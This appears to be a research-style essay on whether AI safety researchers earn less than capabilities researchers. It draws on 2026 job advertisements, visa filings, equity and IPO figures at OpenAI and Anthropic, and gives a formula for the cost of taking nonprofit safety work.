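Other jobs match less exactly. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment Science* job was to train models to follow users' intentions and admit their mistakes, while its *Research Engineer / Research Scientist, Post-Training* job was to improve models before they went into ChatGPT. Its *Researcher, Misalignment Research* job was to demonstrate how AI systems could deceive people or seek power, while its *Researcher, Agent Post-Training, API & Power-Users* job was to make models better at using tools and writing code.

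The autumn jobs include OpenAI's *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations*, on preventing harmful actions by AI agents, and its *Research Engineer / Research Scientist- Personal AGI (Post Training)*, on the models behind ChatGPT. In November, OpenAI was advertising a general alignment job, *Researcher, Alignment*, and two capabilities jobs. *Researcher, Training* involves designing the architecture of OpenAI's main models, and *Research Engineer/Research Scientist, RL/Reasoning* is with the team that created the reasoning models o1 and o3.

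The alignment job in November had a salary range of $295,000 to $500,000, with a midpoint of $397,500. The training job had a range of $300,000 to $600,000, with a midpoint of $450,000. The midpoint for the capabilities researcher was therefore $52,500, or 13%, higher.

| Online in 2026 | Safety job | Capabilities job | Capabilities midpoint minus safety midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Alignment Science, $250,000–445,000 | Post-Training, $295,000–555,000 | $77,500 |
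| June | Misalignment Research, $295,000–445,000 | Agent Post-Training, $295,000–445,000 | $0 |
| June (safety), August (capabilities) | Self-improvement safety, $295,000–445,000 | Self-improvement, $295,000–445,000 | $0 |
| September (safety), October (capabilities) | Agent Safety, $380,000–500,000 | Personal AGI, $380,000–500,000 | $0 |
| November | Alignment, $295,000–500,000 | Training, $300,000–600,000 | $52,500 |
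| November | Alignment, $295,000–500,000 | RL/Reasoning, $295,000–445,000 | −$27,500 |

Comparing other pairs of jobs would give different results. Three other OpenAI safety jobs were online in the summer: *Researcher, Pretraining Safety* and *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations*, both at $295,000 to $445,000, and *Researcher, Alignment CoT Monitorability*, at $250,000 to $445,000. The general alignment job also had a range of $250,000 to $445,000 in May, when a job board listed it as OpenAI's *Researcher*. Among OpenAI's capabilities jobs, *Researcher, Context* (2026) offered $250,000 to $380,000, *Researcher, Synthetic RL* offered $295,000 to $445,000, and a second job with the Personal AGI team offered $380,000 to $500,000.

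That makes ten safety salary ranges and nine capabilities ranges between May and November, counting two safety jobs twice because their pay changed. The median midpoint was $370,000 for both groups. The average midpoint was $380,000 for safety and about $394,000 for capabilities, a gap of less than 4%. OpenAI also had other research jobs open, so a gap that small could easily be chance.

OpenAI seems to set these salaries from a few standard ranges. Eight of the nineteen salaries were $295,000 to $445,000, four for safety jobs and four for capabilities jobs. Another four were $380,000 to $500,000, two for each kind of job. OpenAI's *Researcher, Pretraining Safety* (2025) and an older version of its *Researcher, Synthetic RL* both offered $310,000 to $460,000, and the company later cut both ranges by $15,000 at each end. Thomas Kwa quoted the $310,000 to $460,000 range on the EA Forum as safety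 pay at OpenAI, but the company also offered it for at least one capabilities job.

The remaining differences mostly favour capabilities. The two highest maximums, $555,000 and $600,000, were for capabilities jobs, and three safety jobs had ranges starting at $250,000, compared with one capabilities job. Capabilities staff may also get raises sooner. In June, OpenAI was already offering up to $500,000 for the second Personal AGI job, but no more than $445,000 for any of the four safety jobs. By October, two safety jobs had the higher range.

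Experience explains some of this. For the training job, OpenAI wants people who have contributed to major training runs. Few people have, so OpenAI may be paying for that experience rather than for the topic. The misalignment job asks for at least four years of relevant experience, while the agent post-training job has the same salary range and no stated minimum, so safety may pay slightly less for the same experience. By contrast, the agent safety job is among the best-paid safety jobs and requires no earlier safety work. OpenAI may need more people in safety. On December 4, it had at least 15 differently titled researcher vacancies in its safety and alignment teams.

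The most senior safety job that OpenAI has advertised recently was head of preparedness, covering dangers such as cyberattacks and harm to users' mental health. In December 2025 it offered $555,000 a year plus equity (Fortune, 2025), and OpenAI's *Head of Preparedness* lists the full $555,000 as base salary. That was 21% more than the top of the range advertised two months earlier for a pretraining safety researcher. But by June 2026, a post-training researcher with no management duties could earn the same $555,000. Salary is a poor guide to total pay at that level, because a senior hire's equity is probably worth much more.

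### Advertised salaries at Anthropic

Anthropic's ranges are wider and changed more during the year. In January 2026, Anthropic offered $315,000 to $340,000 for an alignment researcher in San Francisco and $340,000 to $425,000 for a *Research Engineer, Pre-training*, so the highest salary offered for the alignment role equaled the lowest for the pretraining role. But in the same month it offered $315,000 to $560,000 for an interpretability researcher, so some safety researchers could earn more than pretraining engineers.

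By March, Anthropic had raised its alignment salary range to $350,000–$500,000 and was offering $350,000–$850,000 for its *Research Scientist, Interpretability* job. Both ranges were unchanged in June, when Anthropic also offered $350,000–$850,000 for its *Research Engineer, Pretraining* job. In July, the jobs board of Index Ventures, an investment firm, listed a job on Anthropic's post-training team at $350,000–$500,000.

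| Online in 2026 | Safety job | Capabilities job | Capabilities midpoint minus safety midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Alignment Science, $315,000–340,000 | Pre-training, $340,000–425,000 | $55,000 |
| January | Interpretability, $315,000–560,000 | Pre-training, $340,000–425,000 | −$55,000 |
| June | Interpretability, $350,000–850,000 | Pretraining, $350,000–850,000 | $0 |
| June | Alignment Science, $350,000–500,000 | Pretraining, $350,000–850,000 | $175,000 |
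| June (safety), July (capabilities) | Alignment Science, $350,000–500,000 | Post-training, $350,000–500,000 | $0 |

Whether Anthropic pays safety researchers less depends on their team. In June, pay for alignment was as far below pay for interpretability as it was below pay for pretraining. The Frontier Red Team, which tests for dangerous capabilities, was also in the higher range, with a job advertised at $350,000 to $850,000 in February. In Anthropic's London advertisements, the maximum for pretraining was also far above the maximum for alignment.

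Midpoints are less informative when the range is this wide. All five jobs had the same $350,000 minimum by the summer, so a new alignment researcher and a new pretraining engineer might start on the same salary. The gap would appear only as they became more senior, or if Anthropic hired more experienced people for pretraining. The interpretability job is also for fairly accomplished people, since Anthropic directs applicants without publications to a separate engineering job.

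Some of the increase since January may also reflect a change in what the figures cover. Anthropic described the January range for alignment as "expected base compensation" and mentioned possible incentive pay on top. By March, it called the figure an "annual compensation range" and no longer mentioned incentive pay. If it had folded bonuses into salaries, pay rose by less than the ranges did.

The best-paid job in January was a capabilities role, Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Universes*, which offered $500,000 to $850,000 for building realistic simulated settings where models learn long, complicated tasks. Its midpoint of $675,000 was more than twice the alignment midpoint at the time, and its minimum was higher than that of any safety job in the table. Anthropic wanted good research taste or senior technical experience, so part of this premium probably reflects seniority.

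Capabilities salaries did not always rise first. In May, two months after Anthropic raised its interpretability range, a jobs board still listed a pretraining scaling job there at $315,000 to $560,000. Such boards can be out of date, but this listing gives no sign that Anthropic raises safety teams' pay last.

The comparison also depends on counting post-training as capabilities research. Anthropic's post-training job involves RLHF and "other alignment methodologies", but the job's purpose is to improve the models the company sells. Counting it as safety work would leave only pretraining and simulated training settings as capabilities research, and would make the gap in favour of capabilities larger.

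Google DeepMind is harder to compare because much of its safety research takes place in London, where employers don't have to advertise salaries. Google sets a pay range for each level of technical staff, so a safety researcher and a capabilities researcher at the same level probably have similar base salaries. A manager could still favour one of them through bonuses, shares or faster promotion, which a job advertisement wouldn't show.

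Labs have a good commercial reason to pay safety and capabilities researchers equally. Many researchers could do either kind of work, so a lab that paid less for safety would lose safety staff to its own capabilities teams. But people who care a lot about reducing risk might accept less money to work on it, and an employer could take advantage of that to pay them less. OpenAI's standard ranges suggest that it doesn't do this with base salaries for most jobs.

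### Salaries in Anthropic's visa filings

Visa filings list salaries for particular jobs, so they should be more precise than advertised ranges. In Anthropic's filings for 2026, base salaries for a "member of technical staff" in research or development ran from $133,952 to $1.38 million, according to Finance.ua's summary of a Business Insider analysis. The second-highest salary was $1.12 million.

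The job title is as vague here as in OpenAI's filings, so these salaries can't be used to compare safety pay with capabilities pay. Either of the two people paid more than $1 million might be a scientist who designs models, an experienced manager whom Anthropic recruited from a rival, or a safety researcher.

One category, reinforcement learning researchers, names a research topic, and its salaries ranged from $112,778 to $500,000. But there is no matching category for alignment or interpretability, and some safety researchers use reinforcement learning too. The lowest figures are far below any in the research advertisements, perhaps because employers can enter a salary range on the form and the bottom of that range only has to meet a legal minimum.

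The filings are more useful for checking advertised salary ranges, which miss some of the best-paid people. Two salaries in the filings are above $1 million, well beyond the $850,000 maximum that Anthropic advertised. If the people paid above the advertised ranges are mostly capabilities researchers, comparing advertised salaries would understate the pay gap between capabilities and safety researchers.

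### Equal stakes for Anthropic's founders

Chris Olah, who leads Anthropic's interpretability research and is one of its seven founders, may be the best-paid safety researcher in the world. Each founder holds between 231 million and 244 million shares, about 1.4% to 1.5% of the company, according to *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* (Gerut, 2026). Olah therefore owns almost as much of Anthropic as another founder, the chief compute officer, who secures the computing power for training.

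The founders originally received equal shares, and each also had 2,185,400 options ready to exercise and 639,500 RSUs due to vest soon after the listing. Anthropic's filing gives salaries only for Dario and Daniela Amodei, who each earned $654,167 in 2025 and got a raise to $1.4 million in July 2026. But it states that "Each co-founder is paid equal compensation", which would put Olah on the same salary.

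Founders are a poor sample for judging what a company pays for safety work. There are only seven of them, and they own so much because they started the company together, before anyone knew how much each person's work would be worth. Their equal holdings also don't depend on their roles. Jack Clark, a former journalist who works on policy, has the same options and RSUs as the founders who train models, but this doesn't show that labs pay policy staff and model builders equally. Robin Ferracone, a pay consultant whom Gerut interviewed, called the arrangement unusual even for founders.

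At least one lab has made a safety researcher, Chris Olah, as rich as its leading capabilities researchers, though he could not have become that rich by applying for an interpretability job.

### Offers worth hundreds of millions of dollars

In the summer of 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, began offering senior staff at rival labs packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and in rare cases up to $1 billion. More than 20 people left OpenAI for Meta, including Shengjia Zhao, a co-creator of ChatGPT. These figures come from NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Outpaces Tech Companies With $1.5 Million Stock Compensation Per Employee*, which summarised a Wall Street Journal report. The packages usually include shares and last several years, so their totals aren't comparable with a yearly salary.

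In August 2025, OpenAI responded to Meta's recruiting with one-off bonuses for some of its research and engineering staff, a few of them worth millions of dollars. Press reports listed safety among the eligible areas, along with applied engineering and scaling. The size of the bonus depended on role and seniority. The largest bonuses were for the researchers OpenAI was most afraid of losing, and Meta was mainly trying to hire people who could help it build better models.

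Dario Amodei said in a podcast interview that summer that Anthropic, by contrast, gave each candidate a level, did not negotiate it, and would not match Meta's offers to individuals. A policy like that protects safety researchers from falling behind colleagues with better outside offers. It also means a capabilities researcher with a huge offer could get that pay only by leaving.

None of the widely reported offers of $100 million or more went to someone known mainly for safety research. This is limited evidence about safety researchers' pay, because most offers stay private and journalists write about the most famous people. Meta hired alignment researchers for its new laboratory, including Summer Yue from the data company Scale AI, but their pay is not public, and one of them may have received a very large package. Still, if Meta had offered a safety researcher $200 million, the offer would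 probably have leaked, as many similar ones did.

### Small differences in skill and large differences in pay

Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) offers an explanation for such extreme pay. It estimates that the best-known researchers at frontier labs earn over $30 million a year, more than ten times as much as most of their colleagues. The economist Sherwin Rosen showed that a worker who is only slightly better than others can earn far more than they do when one person's work can reach a very large market and several good workers can't replace an excellent one.

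Epoch AI illustrates the second condition with a lab that has only enough computing power for ten large experiments at a time. A very good researcher gets useful insights from two of them, and a superstar gets insights from three. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't help much, because they find the same two insights. The third insight is valuable because of the first condition, since it goes into a model that hundreds of millions of people use. If it adds 1% to product revenue of $20 billion a year, it is worth $200 million a year, so the lab could pay the superstar $30 million and keep most of the gain.

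Competition raises pay further. If labs believe that the first to automate most human work will gain enormously, even a small improvement in their chances is worth a lot to them. Epoch AI also mentions other reasons for high pay, such as management duties and knowledge of a rival's secret experiments. Its account is plausible but hard to test because, as it admits, nobody has a good way to measure a researcher's quality.

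Safety research partly meets Rosen's conditions. A better method for detecting deception could also go into a model with a billion users, and ten average researchers might not find what one excellent researcher would. But while a lab can charge customers for a more capable model, most of the benefit of avoiding a catastrophe goes to people who pay the lab nothing. So an excellent safety researcher is worth a superstar's pay to a company only if the work also helps it sell more, release a model sooner or avoid an expensive failure.

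Safety researchers also have less confidential knowledge that a rival would pay for. OpenAI wants its alignment science and monitorability researchers to produce publishable work, and its misalignment team shares findings with other labs. Rivals can read those results without hiring the researchers, whereas knowledge of how OpenAI trains its best models comes mainly from people who have done it. This difference would tend to keep the highest safety salaries below the highest capabilities salaries, even at a company that valued both kinds of work equally.

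### Typical pay and top pay

A lab can pay most safety and capabilities researchers the same and still have a large gap in average pay if a few capabilities researchers earn far more. For example, a lab might have 100 safety researchers and 100 capabilities researchers who all earn $1 million a year in total compensation, except for two capabilities researchers who earn $50 million each. The median would be $1 million in both groups, but the average would be $1 million for safety and $1.98 million for capabilities.

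People could cite the median to argue that labs pay both groups the same, or the average to argue that safety researchers earn half as much. The median is the better guide for an ordinary researcher at this lab, who would lose no pay by choosing safety. Either of the two superstars might give up $49 million a year by making that choice.

A newcomer doesn't know which of these people they will become. If they have a 2% chance of becoming a superstar, choosing safety costs them an average of $980,000 a year, nearly half their expected pay. But a 2% chance of having 50 times as much to spend is worth only about as much as a guaranteed 8% raise (0.02 × ln 50 ≈ 0.08) by the logarithmic measure of well-being that Vasco Grilo used in the argument about MIRI's salaries.

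The odds of earning top pay are unknown and vary from person to person. A new graduate who joins an alignment team probably gives up a very small chance of it. Rivals would bid for someone who has already led a major training run, so that person could lose tens of millions of dollars by moving to safety, even at the same base salary.

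## What company shares add

Getting company shares now makes a bigger difference to most people's pay than choosing between safety and capabilities research. Safety researchers can get shares at frontier labs but not at other employers. The best-paid capabilities job that Anthropic advertised in January 2026 had a salary midpoint about $350,000 higher than its alignment job, but a lab researcher's shares can be worth millions of dollars a year.

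Before OpenAI and Anthropic gave their safety staff equity, few safety researchers worked at companies, so it was hard to tell how much of the pay difference between safety and capabilities researchers came from their topic and how much from their employer. Since then, the widest pay gap has been between lab staff and everyone else.

This assumes that labs give both groups similar amounts of equity, but no lab publishes its grants by team. Suppose a lab gave capabilities researchers $2 million in shares a year and safety researchers $1 million. If salaries were equal everywhere, a safety researcher there would earn $1 million less than a capabilities colleague and $1 million more than someone at a nonprofit, so topic and employer would affect pay equally. The limited evidence suggests that start date has mattered more than topic, at least at Anthropic. Andrew Benson of the share marketplace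 Hill thinks that joining early increased an employee's wealth there more than being senior did, according to International Business Times. Anthropic offered equity even for administrative posts, and its founders hold nearly equal stakes whatever they work on.

### OpenAI's average of $1.5 million

OpenAI's stock pay in 2025 averaged about $1.5 million per employee across roughly 4,000 people, according to *OpenAI Is Paying Employees More Than Any Major Tech Startup in History*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times. Adjusted for inflation, that was 34 times the average at 18 other large technology companies in the year before they went public. OpenAI's average implies a total of about $6 billion for 2025. Muppidi and Mascarenhas, in *AI Investors' Dilution Dilemma; Dueling Open Letters for Maguire*, put the 2024 total at $4.4 billion, more than five times the 2023 total.

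The average is a poor guide to what a safety researcher at OpenAI receives. It covers everyone from salespeople to the scientists Meta was trying to hire, and a few very large grants can raise the average a lot. If 100 people got $20 million each, they would account for a third of the $6 billion, and the other 3,900 would average about $1 million. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had no equity.

The figure is also partly a forecast, because it comes from financial data that OpenAI showed investors in the summer of 2025. And it is an accounting cost, which companies normally spread over the period in which staff earn their shares, so someone who joined in November with a $4 million grant would have added little to the 2025 total.

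Fore (2026), in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*, suggests that top staff probably get more than the average, which seems right. For research scientists, Fore cites Tim Tully, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, who put their grants at $2 million to $4 million at a start-up that has reached its fourth main funding round. If such a grant vests over four years, it is worth only $500,000 to $1 million a year.

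Even the bottom of that range would create a large gap between employers. Shares worth $500,000 a year would roughly match the highest salary METR advertised in 2026, and a lab researcher would receive them on top of a salary.

### What Anthropic's filing reveals

Anthropic's stock-market filing has firmer figures, though they are just as easy to misread. Anthropic split each share into ten in September 2026, and all prices below are for the new shares.

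At the end of June 2026, Anthropic's outstanding options were worth $98.2 billion more than it would cost to exercise them, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026). The average exercise price was $2.89. By the end of September, the gain had reached $119 billion, according to VCCircle's *Anthropic's record $81-bn IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*. The company then had about 5,300 employees, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024.

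Dividing $98.2 billion by 5,300 staff gives $18.5 million each, but that isn't a typical holding, because most of the staff arrived too late to get most of the options. Headcount grew by about 170% in the year to September 2026, so at least 3,300 of the 5,300 had been there for less than a year. Anthropic's exercise price had risen to $17.66 by February 2026, according to Financial Express (2026). The average across all the options was $2.89, so at most about 16% of them can have had an exercise price that high, even if the rest had been free. The great majority of the options therefore date from when the company was much smaller.

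Some individuals also hold a great many options. Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, received 14 million on joining in 2024. That is about 0.8% of all options outstanding in September 2026, for one of 5,300 employees. The 5,300 excludes former employees, who can also hold options.

The $98.2 billion excludes shares that staff already own because they have exercised their options, so it understates the wealth of early employees. It also excludes RSUs, which make up much of the equity of recent recruits. But only about half of the $98.2 billion had vested, so some holders would lose part of their options if they left.

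NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old* (2026) adds the RSUs and reaches a much higher average. In September there were 1.77 billion options and 1.03 billion RSUs. At $83 a share, Anthropic's price in the November listing, they cover $232.5 billion of stock, or $43.9 million per employee. Subtracting the cost of exercising the options lowers the average by about $1 million. This figure is more complete, but it is still an average across employees.

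In Hill's model, about 600 employees hold more than $100 million and another 2,800 hold more than $10 million. If this is right, the median employee has over $10 million, though probably well under $44 million. Investors quoted in Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* (2026) estimate that 400 or more employees hold over $100 million. Nobody outside the company can check these estimates.

### Stock pay as an expense

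Anthropic recorded $2.2 billion of stock-based pay as an expense in the first half of 2026, up from $286 million a year earlier, according to NDTV Profit. That is an annual rate of about $830,000 per person across 5,300 people, which would put Anthropic well below OpenAI.

But the $2.2 billion leaves out the RSUs, most of which depended on a listing as well as four years of work. Accounting rules let a company ignore the cost of such awards until a listing is probable, and Anthropic did not yet consider its listing probable. If it had listed on June 30, it would have recorded another $2.9 billion at once for work staff had already done, and a further $23.7 billion over an average of about 2.1 years. The $23.7 billion works out to very roughly $11 billion a year, or $2 million per employee, so Anthropic's stock pay per head is probably higher than OpenAI's was in 2025.

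The expense is much smaller than the $98.2 billion partly because it is based on each award's value on the day Anthropic grants it, regardless of later changes in the share price. It is therefore closer to what the company thought it was paying people, while the $98.2 billion is closer to what they ended up with.

### The gain on 10,000 options

In June 2025, Anthropic's exercise price was $2.38. The table shows the pre-tax gain on 10,000 options from that month. In April 2026, Anthropic held a tender offer at $25.91 a share, in which current and former employees and some other shareholders sold about 180 million shares for $4.66 billion. The later prices come from WGCU, finanzen.at's *Anthropic Stock Is Following SpaceX's Path. Should Investors Be Concerned?* (2026) and *Anthropic Aktie auf Rekordhoch* (2026), a German market report.

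| Date | Share price | Gain on 10,000 options |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026, tender offer | $25.91 | $235,000 |
| November 19, listing price | $83.00 | $806,000 |
| November 19, end of first day | $97.17 | $948,000 |
| November 25, lowest point | $73.85 | $715,000 |
| December 4, close | $126.00 | $1,236,000 |

The research jobs METR advertised in spring 2025 had a salary midpoint of $217,000. The Anthropic researcher's gain is a little more than one year of that salary at the tender price and nearly four years at the listing price, and it would have come on top of the researcher's own salary.

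A grant of 10,000 options is very small. At $2.38 each, they covered only $23,800 of stock, so a researcher who joined in June 2025 almost certainly got many more. If Anthropic offered someone $2 million in equity, the bottom of Tully's range, and valued it at the $5.61 a share that investors had paid that March, the grant would be about 356,000 options. The gain at the listing price would be $28.7 million, which would take 132 years to earn at METR's midpoint.

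### Turning shares into cash

The researcher with 10,000 options could not have collected the full $806,000 on the day of the listing. If the options vested over four years with a one-year cliff, as Rao's did, none had vested by the April tender offer. By November 19, seventeen months' worth had vested, which was about 3,540 options with a gain of $286,000 at the listing price. Staff could sell 10% on the first day. If that meant 10% of their vested options, the researcher could have made about $28,500 before tax.

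Once staff have had the chance to sell another 35% after Anthropic's 2026 results, many will have to use trading plans set up in advance, according to Mint. These plans reduce the risk of insider trading but also prevent staff from reacting quickly if the share price drops.

A highly paid Californian can lose about half of the income from RSUs or ordinary options to federal and state tax. Incentive stock options can qualify for the lower rates on capital gains, but exercising them may trigger a separate minimum tax, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI Employee Stock Compensation*. An employee could therefore owe tax before a listing on shares they had no way to sell. Nonprofit salaries are usually taxed at a lower average rate because they are smaller, so pre-tax figures somewhat overstate the gap.

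The price can also fall before staff are free to sell. Anthropic's shares reached $115.10 on their first day and closed below the $83 listing price three trading days later, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic Had the Biggest IPO Ever. The Trade Is Already Unraveling*. They hit a low of $73.85 the next day and then rose by 71% to their December 4 close. SpaceX's shares, which listed in June, climbed from $135 to more than $225 within three trading sessions and later dropped to about $108. Anthropic is still losing money, including $23.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and has promised to spend about $895 billion on computing power. Its shares could lose much of their value if its sales stopped growing fast enough to cover that spending.

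A fall in the share price would hurt recent recruits most. Someone with options exercisable at $2.38 would still make a profit if the price fell 95% from its December level. Someone who joins in December 2026 and receives RSUs valued at $126 each loses half the expected value of their equity if the price halves, and may lose their job in the same downturn.

OpenAI's staff face a different risk because the company hasn't gone public, and Altman has postponed the listing, probably until 2027. Until then, staff can sell shares only when OpenAI arranges or permits it, and the $1.5 million average is an estimate of their shares' value.

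### What shares were worth on the day of joining

The equity that a nonprofit researcher turned down can be valued at what it was reasonably expected to be worth at the time of the offer or at what it later became worth, and the two values can differ greatly. Options on $1 million of Anthropic stock from 2024 were worth about $66 million on average at the listing, according to a New York Times analysis that Weinberg reported. Over a four-year vesting period, someone who refused that grant gave up $250,000 a year at its estimated value in 2024, or $16.5 million a year at its value at the listing.

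Expected value is the better measure of what a person knowingly sacrificed. Anthropic had sales of only about $41 million in 2023, and few well-known venture capital firms had invested, so nobody who turned down a job there in early 2024 thought they were refusing $66 million. Realised value matters for other questions, such as whether a safety researcher at a lab now has a large financial stake in its success. People also tend to mean realised value when they say that safety researchers are rich.

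Even the expected value of a grant depends on which share price the company uses. Anthropic's average exercise price in 2024 was $1.30, based on the estimated value of an ordinary share. That March, investors paid $3.00 for preferred shares, whose owners are paid before ordinary shareholders if the company is sold or closed. A grant of "$1 million" could mean about 769,000 options at the first price or 333,000 at the second. At the listing price, the larger grant would gain $63 million and the smaller $27 million.

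The difference between expected and realised value has shrunk for more recent recruits. The accounting figures imply that Anthropic's outstanding RSUs were worth less than $30 each, on average, when it granted them. At $83 they had roughly tripled, which is a very good return but far less than 66 times. Since the listing, candidates can look up the share price on the day of the offer, so a safety researcher who turns Anthropic down now knows fairly well what they are giving up.

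### Whether Anthropic's first safety staff took a pay cut

The people who joined Anthropic between 2021 and 2023 had the most to gain from company shares, though they had the least reason to expect that gain. Forge Global's *Anthropic stock* lists the price investors paid in each funding round. The table converts these to prices per new share and compares them with the listing price.

| Funding round | Price per share | Company valuation | Rise by the listing |
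|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | $0.26 | $623 million | 323 times |
| April 2022 | $1.12 | $4.0 billion | 74 times |
| May 2023 | $1.12 | $4.6 billion | 74 times |
| October 2023 | $3.00 | $14.6 billion | 28 times |
| March 2025 | $5.61 | $61.5 billion | 15 times |
| September 2025 | $14.10 | $183 billion | 6 times |
| February 2026 | $25.91 | $380 billion | 3 times |

(Forge Global dates the second round to February 2023, but Anthropic announced it in April 2022.)

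Comparing valuations instead of share prices greatly overstates what early staff gained. Anthropic's valuation rose about 2,400-fold between May 2021 and the listing, but its share price rose 323-fold because the company kept issuing new shares. Between October 2023 and March 2025, the valuation more than quadrupled while the share price less than doubled.

Anthropic's salaries for ordinary staff in 2021 are not public, so the following example is invented. Suppose a safety researcher earned $600,000 a year at another lab, including shares that were easy to sell. In May 2021 they moved to Anthropic for a salary of $300,000 and options on 0.1% of the company, vesting over four years. At the investors' valuation, 0.1% was worth $623,000, or about $156,000 a year. Their total pay was then $456,000 a year, a cut of $144,000. This overstates the options' value, because it treats them as preferred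 shares with no exercise price.

At the listing price, those options were worth about $200 million.

So a researcher like this took a pay cut by any estimate that investors would have accepted in 2021, though the shares later became worth a fortune. The cut need not have felt like a sacrifice, even financially, because a 2% chance that the shares would rise 100-fold was enough to cover the $1.2 million in pay given up over four years (0.02 × 100 × $623,000 ≈ $1.25 million). People who worried about AI because they expected it to become very powerful soon had more reason than most to believe in such a rise. Lillian Li, a technology investor who first met Anthropic's executives in 2023, told Weinberg that researcher friends in AI all sensed that the next five years would look very different.

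However, most people value a small chance of a fortune at less than its average payoff. The early signs at Anthropic were also mixed. Its share price was the same in May 2023 as in April 2022, and between those dates the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder Sam Bankman-Fried had led the 2022 round, went bankrupt. Promising AI companies can fail to make their staff rich. For example, Element AI, the Canadian lab that tried to count the world's AI researchers, reportedly sold itself in 2020 for less than it had raised from investors.

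The size of the pay cut also depended on where people had worked before. Evan Hubinger, who earned just under $150,000 a year at MIRI, later moved to Anthropic and probably took no cut. People who left OpenAI gave up more, including the chance to earn further equity in a company that investors have since valued at $852 billion. Part of their gain at Anthropic replaced a gain they might have made by staying.

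No public evidence suggests that capabilities researchers who joined Anthropic in those years got a better deal than safety researchers. They too exchanged a safer income for options in an unproven company. Any pay the first safety staff gave up seems to have been the result of joining a start-up rather than of working on safety. Safety researchers who stayed at nonprofits had no comparable chance of making up lost pay.

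## The job a safety researcher could have had instead

How much pay a nonprofit safety researcher gives up depends mainly on whether a frontier lab would have hired them to do capabilities research. At 2026 pay, someone certain to get a lab job might give up about $600,000 a year, while someone with a one-in-five chance would give up almost nothing on average. Experienced researchers at organisations such as METR are probably closer to the first case, and most newcomers to the second.

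### A formula for the cost

Four quantities determine the yearly cost of a safety job. C is what the person would earn in capabilities research at a lab, and p is the chance that a lab would hire them for it. A is the pay in their next-best job, and W is the pay in the safety job. The cost is what they could expect to earn elsewhere minus what they earn now:

cost = pC + (1 − p)A − W

The following values are illustrative. W is $395,000, about the middle of the range METR advertised in mid-2026. C is $1 million, including shares. A is $250,000, which an experienced software engineer might earn at an ordinary technology company. If p is 1, the cost is $605,000 a year. If p is 0.2, the person could expect an average of $400,000 elsewhere, so the cost is $5,000. The cost is zero when p is about 0.193, and below that the safety job pays more than the person could expect to earn elsewhere.

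The $5,000 loss is an average. Out of 100 researchers with a p of 0.2, about 20 would have got the lab job, and they lose $605,000 a year each. The other 80 gain $145,000 a year each. Two people could therefore describe the same employer very differently, depending on which group they mostly know.

Most safety nonprofits pay less than METR. The table also includes W values of $250,000 and $178,000, the latter being the most common salary Kidd found in nonprofits' 2023 tax filings. A minus sign means the researcher gains.

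| Chance of a lab job (p) | Cost if W = $395,000 | Cost if W = $250,000 | Cost if W = $178,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −$145,000 | $0 | $72,000 |
| 0.2 | $5,000 | $150,000 | $222,000 |
| 0.5 | $230,000 | $375,000 | $447,000 |
| 1 | $605,000 | $750,000 | $822,000 |

If W is lower than A, safety work costs money even for someone no lab would hire. But p usually matters more than W. Raising p by ten percentage points adds about as much to the cost as a $75,000 pay cut.

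The formula treats p as fixed, though a person can apply more than once. Someone with an independent 20% chance each year would have a 49% chance of getting in within three years. A lab that rejects someone may do so again for the same reason, so their real chance is probably between 20% and 49%.

### Leaving a lab and changing teams within one

When a senior engineer leaves a lab's training team for a nonprofit, p is 1 because they already have the lab job, so A drops out of the formula. On the figures above, the engineer gives up $605,000 a year in the middle of METR's pay range and $497,000 at the top. FAR.AI has advertised up to $190,000 for research scientists, so the engineer would give up at least $810,000 a year there.

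That p may not last. Some teams at frontier labs told MATS, in its interviews about what safety employers look for, that in three years AI tools had "completely changed" how they worked. An engineer who spends three years at a nonprofit may find it harder to return at the same level, and the yearly figure leaves out that possible loss.

A researcher who moves from a training team to a safety team at the same lab also has a p of 1, but W is now close to C. If their pay stays the same, the move costs them nothing. In January 2026, Ryan Kidd of MATS said on The Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* that safety staff at frontier labs paid "no tax at all" for their choice of topic. He said people took a pay cut for working at a nonprofit, not for working on safety. He guessed that mid-level staff on labs' safety teams earned over $1 million,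 but said he had no private data.

Labs seem to make it fairly easy for their own engineers to move into safety work. They divide this work into research, which tests new ideas, and implementation, which builds those ideas into products without making the model worse at coding or following instructions. According to MATS, labs fill implementation jobs largely from their existing engineers, who already know the company's systems.

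Choosing safety research over capabilities research can mean a lower salary. At Anthropic in June 2026, the salary midpoint for an alignment researcher was $175,000 below the midpoint for a pretraining engineer. An engineer who moved from the higher midpoint to the lower one would give up that amount, but one who kept their old salary would not.

### The doctoral student's $440,000

The EA Forum estimate puts the cost of a doctorate in alignment at $440,000 over five years, which corresponds to p = 0, A = $123,000 and W = $35,000 in the formula. A doctorate in another branch of computer science would cost about as much, so none of that loss comes from choosing safety.

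Even as an estimate of what a doctorate costs in lost earnings, the figure is rough. If the software salary rose by 5% a year, the loss would be about $505,000. Tax reduces the loss, because a software engineer pays a larger share of their income in tax than a student does. The $123,000 was a lower-quartile salary for software engineers in general, so a new graduate might earn less.

The estimate also leaves out pay after graduation. If the doctorate raises p from 0.05 to 0.2, with C and A at $1 million and $250,000, expected pay rises by $112,500 a year, and the graduate makes up the $440,000 in about four years. Those probabilities are invented, but research experience does seem to help. Kidd said that people who had it before joining MATS did much better there on average, and he advised many students to stay in academia through a PhD.

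A student who starts a doctorate in 2026 also has to guess what employers will want in 2031. Safety organisations told MATS that within two to five years they expected to need fewer junior people to carry out technical work and more people with "research taste", the ability to pick promising questions. A good doctorate may teach research taste, though the field could change a lot in five years.

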